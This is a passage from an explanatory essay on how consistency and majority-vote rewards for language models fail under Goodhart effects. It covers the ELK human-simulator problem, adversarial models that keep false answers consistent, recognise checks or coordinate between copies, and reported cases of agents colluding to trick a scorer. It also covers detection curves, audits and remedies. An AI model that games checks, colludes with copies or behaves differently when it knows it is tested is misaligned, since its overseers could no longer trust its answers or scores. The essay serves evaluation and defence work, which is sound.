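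Agreement is no better. Sixteen simulations of the same person looking at the same video would mostly reach the same conclusion.

One weakness of this argument is that a faithful copy of a real person would fail some checks, because people's probability judgments are often incoherent. Christiano and colleagues assume that people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by conditional probabilities. However, the model can instead simulate an idealized person who is well informed and reasons coherently but lacks one crucial fact.

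### The cost of keeping a false account consistent

Liars often get caught because each new question gives them another chance to contradict themselves, and a dishonest model might have the same problem. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 answers form almost 500,000. A model that invents its answers one at a time has to fit each new answer to all the earlier ones. If the evaluator picks questions at random, the model also has to prepare for a vast number that nobody will ask. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously and suggest that with enough checks, answering honestly might require the least computation.

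A simulated believer avoids most of this work because it derives every answer from one picture of the world. Like an honest reporter, it doesn't need to compare each answer with all the others, so ten times as many questions take about ten times as much work rather than a hundred times.

More demanding checks compare answers across situations. If two situations are almost the same but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there is probably simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Suppose that, over a certain range of plans, the vault stops a thief 1% of the time and the camera is fooled 1% of the time, so the diamond appears safe about 2% of the time. Some of these plans repeatedly access one place in the computer's memory, which helps to corrupt the camera, though no human knows this. With these plans, tampering occurs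 49% of the time and the diamond appears safe about 50% of the time.

A person who sees a diamond that looks safe would consider successful defence and tampering equally likely, and would rarely suspect both at once. With the memory-access plans, the human simulator therefore gives about a 25% chance to a safe diamond and 25% to tampering, but less than 1% to both. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives 1% to a safe diamond, 49% to tampering and about 0.5% to both, which is what independence implies. An evaluator who knows nothing about the memory fault could still notice the human simulator's strange negative correlation and penalize it.

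A more elaborate human simulator could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to remove them. To do this, it needs information about the direction in which people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the full predictor on many situations. Christiano and colleagues reply that a model of intermediate size might find the errors with much less computation. In their example, the intermediate model is twice the size of the human's model of the world, and the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's model. If computation is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take two millionths of the computation of a single run of the predictor. However, the intermediate model would miss any error that only the full predictor can detect, and a check that involved such an error could still expose the simulator.

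Whether honesty takes less computation than simulating a human therefore depends on how the model works. Direct translation may need more computation as the predictor grows, because the reporter has to translate an increasingly unfamiliar description of the world into human terms, while simulating a human needs about the same amount. But the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and a direct translator may be able to look up the result while a simulator has to start again.

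Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. They admit that the argument is "very far from watertight" and that some check might give honest reporters a large advantage. They also work from the worst case, rejecting a training strategy once they find one plausible situation in which it fails. The argument therefore shows that consistency checks cannot guarantee that a capable model is honest, but not that models trained on them are likely to become human simulators.

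The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another consistency check, a winning proposal from a later contest that required a reporter's answers to change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a false picture of the room, and in each new scenario the screen goes up twice as fast. At some speed it goes up between two camera frames, and a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer stays the same. But the evaluator can only measure how much the predictor's internal state changes, which may not match how much the world changes. If the predictor stores its picture as sentences, for example, inserting "not" is a small change to the text but a large change to its meaning.

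Other proposals trained the reporter to give answers that would be useful to a second AI. They included consistency constraints to stop the reporter from passing hidden information to the second AI through made-up answers to questions on which people are uncertain. The Alignment Research Center objected that such constraints leave some answers unconstrained. For instance, what is happening on the dark side of the Moon may have no bearing on any other question, so any answer is consistent. Evaluators can leave out irrelevant questions like this one, but the answer to a relevant question, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera, can be just as unconstrained by what people observe.

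### Coordination between copies and recognition of the check

A model could also pass without simulating a believer if its copies coordinate their answers while the evaluator assumes they are independent. If the copies can exchange information, 16 matching answers may be no stronger evidence than one. Partial dependence also weakens the evidence. By the formula for correlated voters given earlier, 16 votes with an average correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Copies of the same model may not need to communicate, because each could predict the others' likely answer and give the same one.

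A model might also recognize when several questions belong to one check. It could then answer those questions carefully and be careless or dishonest elsewhere. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of the checks and avoids all violations on them. Its average violation would fall from, say, 0.030 to 0.003, although its answers to ordinary users would be no more consistent than before.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because they judged the models they optimized, which had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the smooth relationships they measured might break down once models could do this.

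Evidence from 2026 shows that models have some of the abilities needed to pass without being right. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board, where many of them worked together on ways to trick an automated scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models in a simulated cyberattack partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be being tested.

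The two investigations show that agents can coordinate against a scorer and that awareness of a test may affect behaviour, but neither tested a consistency score. If training rewards consistency and a model has some reason to give false answers, it is reasonable to infer that the model would use these abilities to give coherent but false answers.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because it compares a model's answers to related questions. It defines deception as strategic inconsistency, in which a model answers correctly in one context but falsely in another to serve a hidden objective. For example, a model might correctly answer "Intel" to one question and switch to "AMD" when a later question contains a cue in favour of AMD. This method can catch a model that contradicts itself, but it would classify a model that keeps its false account consistent as hallucinating.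 It therefore can't show how reliable consistency scores are against the most capable kind of adversary.

An experiment on this question would also have to establish intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that training can make a model respond to a trigger with a falsehood that has little connection to what it believes. The training may also have taught the model that the trigger changes which answer is right. A convincing experiment would need independent evidence that the model knew the correct answer, and evidence that its false answers changed when the check or its incentives changed.

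### Assumptions to verify

An evaluator who relies on agreement must check that the samples are independent. Each copy should run without access to files, memory, caches or tools that another copy can change, and someone should check the logs for contact between them. A statistical test can reveal channels that nobody thought of. The evaluator runs the same questions twice, once with the copies in parallel and once with each copy alone in a freshly reset environment. If agreement is higher in parallel, the copies are probably communicating. With 400 questions and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the difference per question, the average difference is accurate to within about 0.02. Passing this test rules out most communication, but the copies can still share a misconception or independently choose the same false answer.

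The checks also have to be unpredictable. The evaluator can collect answers from ordinary use first, then choose some at random and ask the related questions later in separate sessions. The model cannot fit its original answers to questions that do not exist yet, unless it answers everything from one coherent account. The evaluator should also compare violations on the official checks with violations on related questions that real users asked. If the official checks produce far fewer violations on questions of similar difficulty, the model may be recognizing the checks.

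Another test is to mix check questions with an equal number of real ones and ask the model which are which. A success rate well above half shows that it can tell them apart. A rate near half is weaker evidence that it can't, because a model could hide this ability by answering at random.

Neither precaution helps against a simulated believer, whose answers are consistent whatever the evaluator asks. To detect one, the evaluator needs to audit some answers, checking them against the truth by a method that does not depend on what the model says. The choice of questions matters more than their number. If a human simulator and an honest model would disagree on 1% of questions, the evaluator has to audit 299 random ones for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. If they would disagree on half, five are enough.

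To find such questions, the evaluator needs cases that the model's usual judges would get wrong on the evidence they have, but where someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator might exploit one of 100 possible software faults. Observers who have thought of only a few others will miss it, but the operator can label the case correctly. For other models, an evaluator could use records that the usual judges have not seen, or historical cases whose real explanation emerged later. The model must not be able to find the hidden information, for example in its training data.

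Such audits can expose a model that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the best-informed human available, because that model would also find the ninth fault. It would be wrong only about things that no person understands, and the auditors would have no correct label for most of those. Forecasting is a partial exception, because the outcome usually becomes known even if nobody could have explained it beforehand.

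## Telling the four failures apart and choosing a response

Developers need independent audits to detect the adversarial Goodhart effect, in which a model fits its answers to the check. They can detect the other three effects with measurements that take less effort and can be repeated throughout a training run.

### Five curves to plot

The developer needs a few hundred questions with known answers that the model never trains on. At each checkpoint, the developer samples the same number of responses to each question at the same temperature, and plots:

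- the consistency score
- accuracy, for single answers and for majority answers
- the KL divergence from the starting model
- answer diversity, meaning the number of distinct majority answers and the share of questions that get the most common one
- the average length of a response

The score and accuracy should be measured on the same questions, because agreement on the training data also rises when a batch is easy. The diversity of answers is hard to interpret without the answer key. If 7 is the right answer to 3% of the questions and the model gives it to 9%, the model is probably using it as a default. In majority-vote training, the accuracy of the majority answers is also the accuracy of the training labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly separates a model's ability from the quality of its feedback.

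| Curve | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Rises | Keeps rising, sometimes with a jump | Rises | High, especially on checks the model can recognize |
| Accuracy | Rises less than the score suggests | Rises, then falls | Rises no more than in a control, or falls | Looks normal on ordinary labels |
| KL divergence | Grows steadily | May jump as accuracy falls | Grows without a matching gain in accuracy | No typical pattern |
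| Answer diversity | Close to the answer key | Can fall to a single answer | Depends on the shortcut | Close to the answer key |
| Response length | Little change | May change abruptly | Moves with the score if length is the shortcut | Little change |

The curves alone are rarely enough to identify the mechanism. For example, heavy-tailed noise can also make accuracy fall. The next table gives a test for distinguishing each pair of mechanisms.

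| Pair | Test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional or extremal | Measure the score again with fresh samples and new checks | A lucky score falls back, while an extremal one stays high |
| Regressional or causal | Find answers from the starting model that have the same score without any intervention | Equal accuracy suggests noise, and higher accuracy in the starting model suggests a causal effect |
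| Extremal or causal | Make the same comparison at the highest scores | If the starting model's answers are just as inaccurate there, the relation was already different in that range |
| Regressional or adversarial | Audit some answers and look for a pattern in the errors | Noise favours no particular goal |
| Extremal or adversarial | Return to an earlier checkpoint or select less strictly | An extremal failure goes away, while an agent may still give false answers |
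| Causal or adversarial | Vary whether the model can recognize the check | A shortcut appears either way, while an agent may adapt |

The comparison with the starting model comes from Garrabrant's original essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which points out that causal Goodhart disappears if one only samples cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce them. Repaired forecasts can likewise be compared with forecasts that were consistent before any repair. The comparison fails when the starting model never reaches the score in question, because extremal and causal effects then look the same. Measuring again exposes luck in the sampling, but a model that really is consistent and inaccurate will get the same high score every time.

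### An invented run

The numbers below are invented. A developer trains a model with majority-vote rewards on thousands of hard mathematics problems, then tests it on 400 labelled problems, sampling 16 responses to each. The answer key contains 250 distinct answers, and the most common is right for 3% of the problems.

| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
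| Accuracy of single answers | 31% | 40% | 38% | 3% |
| Accuracy of majority answers | 40% | 44% | 40% | 3% |
| KL divergence per token | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Distinct majority answers | 260 | 252 | 205 | 6 |
| Share of problems with the most common answer | 3% | 3% | 9% | 97% |
| Average length in tokens | 620 | 600 | 540 | 90 |
| Right answers among those with agreement of 0.9 or more | 32 of 40 | 84 of 120 | 120 of 240 | 12 of 396 |

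At step 200 the training is working. Accuracy in the high-agreement group has dropped from 80% to 70%, but the group has so few answers that the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 25 points to a rise of 5. If the developer later picks this checkpoint because it had the highest accuracy, the measured 44% will probably be slightly too high. A second labelled set would correct this regressional effect in the estimate.

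Step 400 is the hard case. The accuracy of single answers has fallen by only 2 points, which looks like noise. The developer therefore compares the majority answers problem by problem and finds that 28 went from right to wrong since step 200 and 12 from wrong to right. The net change is −4 points, with a standard error of

√(28 + 12 − 16²/400) / 400 = 1.6 points,

so the interval runs from −7.1 to −0.9. Fresh samples again give an agreement of 0.83, which rules out a lucky score. In the high-agreement group, accuracy is now 50%, against 80% for the starting model at the same level of agreement (interval for the difference: 16 to 44 points). The starting model's confident answers were much better, so training has weakened the link between agreement and accuracy. This is the causal pattern. One answer also turns up three times as often as it should, an early sign of worse to come. The developer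 should stop here and go back to step 200.

By step 600, the model gives almost every problem the same answer. This is obvious from the curves, but it would have been obvious at step 500 too, and the only useful decision is still to return to step 200. The table gives no evidence about whether the model at step 200 is honest.

### Fitted curves of reward against KL divergence

Gao and colleagues related the mechanisms to the shape of a curve. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score served as the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed

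R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n reward would rise in a straight line if β were zero, but a positive β makes it peak at d = α/(2β) and then fall. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which a developer reaches by choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

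Gao and colleagues interpret the two parameters as different Goodhart effects. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and the smaller α to the regressional effect. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect, because the regressional effect with well-behaved noise cannot make the gold reward fall. They expect a causal effect to look like a regressional one in their experiments, since both keep the gold reward below the proxy. A fitted curve therefore can't replace the comparison with the starting model.

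The formulas may not carry over to majority-vote training. Gao and colleagues kept each reward model fixed during optimization, whereas a majority-vote reward changes with the model being trained. In the run by Shafayat and colleagues that ended in one constant answer, the reward and the KL divergence jumped. A smooth curve fitted to the first few hundred steps would probably not have predicted the jump.

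### Cases that fit several labels

A model that gives the same answer to every question shows three of the four failures at once. The failure is extremal because near-perfect agreement on hard problems lies outside the range in which agreement tracked accuracy. It is causal because training raised agreement without making the model better at solving problems. It is also a cobra effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant class as adversarial, because the reward created the behaviour. They write that the forms often occur together.

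The definitions make some overlap unavoidable. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* notes that regressional and extremal effects have statistical definitions, while the adversarial category depends on who is acting. One event can satisfy both kinds of definition. The essay's author has largely come to accept this mixture, but finds the adversarial category too broad to be very useful.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy: Agreement*, Pace (2018) applied the four categories to the use of agreement between people as a sign that they reason and communicate well, which is similar to using consistency scores. Some cases were easy to classify. Someone who seeks out people who come round to their view will end up with people who share their background, such as fellow economists, which is a regressional failure. A boss who rewards agreement attracts yes-men, which is an adversarial failure. Trying to reason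 better by increasing agreement directly is a causal failure.

Pace found power harder to classify. People give in more readily to someone with high status, so a well-meaning manager may seek power simply because arguments then seem to go better. Pace classed this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, but he wasn't sure. He also felt that many of his causal examples could count as regressional. He saw regressional and extremal cases as the same error at very different scales, and separated them by whether they fall within normal experience. For example, it would be sensible to warn someone against trusting people who think alike, but silly to warn them against creating an identical copy of themselves to agree with.

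That last example is normal practice for language models, since 16 samples from one model are answers from identical copies. Whether a failure is regressional or extremal therefore depends on the range of cases the developer has already measured. In the invented run, an agreement of 0.83 would be extreme for the starting model but ordinary for a model at step 400.

Other authors divide the subject differently. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* builds on causal diagrams and sorts the causes by the three features in its title. Majka and colleagues describe formal work that addresses only whether optimizing the proxy helps or harms the goal.

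### When the label matters

When a run is already under way, the developer should first check whether it is helping or harming the model. If accuracy on the labelled questions is falling, they should stop the run, whatever the cause. For example, they can discard a model that gives a constant answer without deciding whether the failure is extremal or causal.

Knowing which failure occurred matters more for the next run. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* groups regressional and extremal effects as mistakes of over-optimization, and optimizing less often helps with both. In the causal case, where the intervention raises the score without improving the answers, optimizing less only reduces the harm, and the developer has to change the reward. Neither optimizing less nor changing the reward is enough against a deceptive model.

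There can also be a practical difference between regressional and extremal effects. Suppose a developer retrains the reward model on fresh labels k times at equal distances during a run. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate the final gold reward by adding up k stretches of length d/k:

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The gain of βd log k comes entirely from the extremal term, while the regressional shortfall stays the same. Fresh labels are therefore worth collecting if accuracy has peaked and started to fall, but they would do little about a shortfall that was there from the start.

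### Responses, costs and gaps

| Response | Failure it addresses | Cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the estimate | Regressional | A labelled sample | Usually the choice itself, and the other three effects |
| More samples or checks | Regressional | More model calls | Errors that the model repeats |
| Early stopping | Extremal, and causal effects that grow with training | A few hundred labels and regular testing | Errors that training has already reinforced |
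| KL limit | Extremal | Memory for a second model, and slower correction of mistakes | Errors that need only a small change in the model |
| Small or easy training sets | Extremal, including constant answers | Less to learn from | Wrong majority answers on the chosen questions |
| Labels fixed in advance by the starting model | Causal, including constant answers | Labels that go out of date | The starting model's mistakes |
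| Flip-rate monitoring | Loss of correct answers during training | Tuning for each dataset | Questions the model never gets right |
| Collapse step | A poor choice of starting model | A run to collapse for each candidate | Failures in the main run |
| External verification | Extremal and causal | A reliable checker, which many fields lack | Wrong answers that pass the checker |
| Isolated copies, hidden checks and audits | Adversarial | Separate infrastructure and expert time | Falsehoods that no auditor can recognize |

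Early stopping has some of the best evidence. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training where accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that point. Because accuracy fluctuates, early stopping needs a rule for when to stop. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) includes, as a comparison, a rule that stops training when accuracy on held-out questions has not improved for two rounds and returns the best checkpoint.

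A KL penalty did much less. When He and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. They conclude that the benefit doesn't justify the drawbacks. But a coefficient of 0.005 is extremely weak. Even if the penalty ties the model to its fixed starting point, the odds of the majority answer can grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, which is effectively no limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strong penalties, which would also hold back right answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping, which is easier to control.

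Small training sets keep the model close to its starting point without a penalty. He et al. measured a KL divergence of only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems. It was about twice as high on 512 problems, where the model collapsed. That difference is too small to make KL divergence a good warning of collapse by itself. Small sets suit test-time training, in which a developer trains the model on the questions it has to answer. Shafayat et al. compared votes of 32 responses before and after such training and found a noticeable but limited improvement.

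With larger sets, a developer can keep only the easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, ranking problems either by the starting model's accuracy, which requires labels, or by how often its answers agreed, which does not. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both reached about the same accuracy as training with gold rewards on the full set.

They also tried labelling each problem once with the starting model's majority answer and never updating the labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary majority voting. Fixed labels remove the incentive for a constant answer, because a model that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only where the label is 1. But they preserve the starting model's errors, and repeated wrong labels harmed the Llama models of Rahman and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues found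 that fixed labels also become less useful as the model changes. Fixed labels are therefore safest when the starting model is mostly right and the run is short.

### Protecting answers that the model is about to lose

Overall accuracy can hide the loss of answers the model used to get right. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no labels, the flip rate, which is the share of recent steps at which a problem's majority answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 41.1% of responses were right while the flip rate was high, compared with 3.3% after it had collapsed.

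Their method, TTRL-Guard, acts on each problem separately. While the flip rate is high, it reduces the majority-vote reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the responses. Once a contested problem has settled on one answer, the method skips 70% of the updates on that problem. It can't distinguish right winning answers from wrong ones, so it also slows learning on problems that have settled on the right answer.

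With ordinary majority-vote training, the Llama model became clearly less accurate on 60.2% of the MATH-500 problems. TTRL-Guard reduced that share to 28.0% and raised accuracy from 52.1% to 57.3%. SCOPE, a rival method that also uses the model's confidence, reached 61.7% accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 57.6% to 59.7%, but that model had lost few answers to begin with.

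The damage figures for the Llama model are hard to reconcile with its accuracy. Lin and colleagues report that ordinary training raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 52.1% while worsening its performance on most of the problems, with an average drop of 0.63 on the worst-hit 53.8%. Given how they define their categories, that drop implies a final accuracy of 45% or less. The figures may come from different checkpoints or sampling settings.

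TTRL-Guard works best when the starting model is right 30% to 70% of the time. Below that range, correct answers are too rare to protect, and above it, few correct answers are at risk. The time per training step rose by 3.8% for the Llama model but fell by 29.3% for a larger Qwen model because skipped updates save computation.

### Choosing a starting model by when it collapses

He and colleagues propose using the collapse step to choose a starting model, because models that collapse later under majority-vote training tend to gain more from gold rewards. Measuring the collapse step for seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them all with gold rewards. The collapse step also predicted the gains better than a common alternative based on how much accuracy rises when a model gets 256 attempts at each problem instead of one.

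The evidence is limited to seven models, so even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.99. He et al. also describe the measure as label-free, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with gold rewards, which requires an answer key. A developer without one could record when nearly every question gets the same answer.

### Verification from outside the model's preferences

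Many of these remedies limit the damage from a reward that reflects the model's own preferences. A more thorough response is to replace that reward with an automatic check, such as running a program against tests or verifying a formal proof, whose result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. He et al. consider such rewards more promising for long training because the checker doesn't get worse as the model changes.

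Their experiment is a halfway case. They trained Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression and then, following a separate prompt, checked it. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Rewarding the model based on its own checks worked much better than rewarding confidence. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered and stayed above half while true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and succeeded with both checking prompts, while the base version succeeded with only one.

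The model in this experiment checked its own answers, so it could make the same mistake in both answering and checking. A few lines of code could check Countdown answers without that risk. But no such code exists for a long-range forecast or a bail decision, where people use consistency scores because they have no other way to check.
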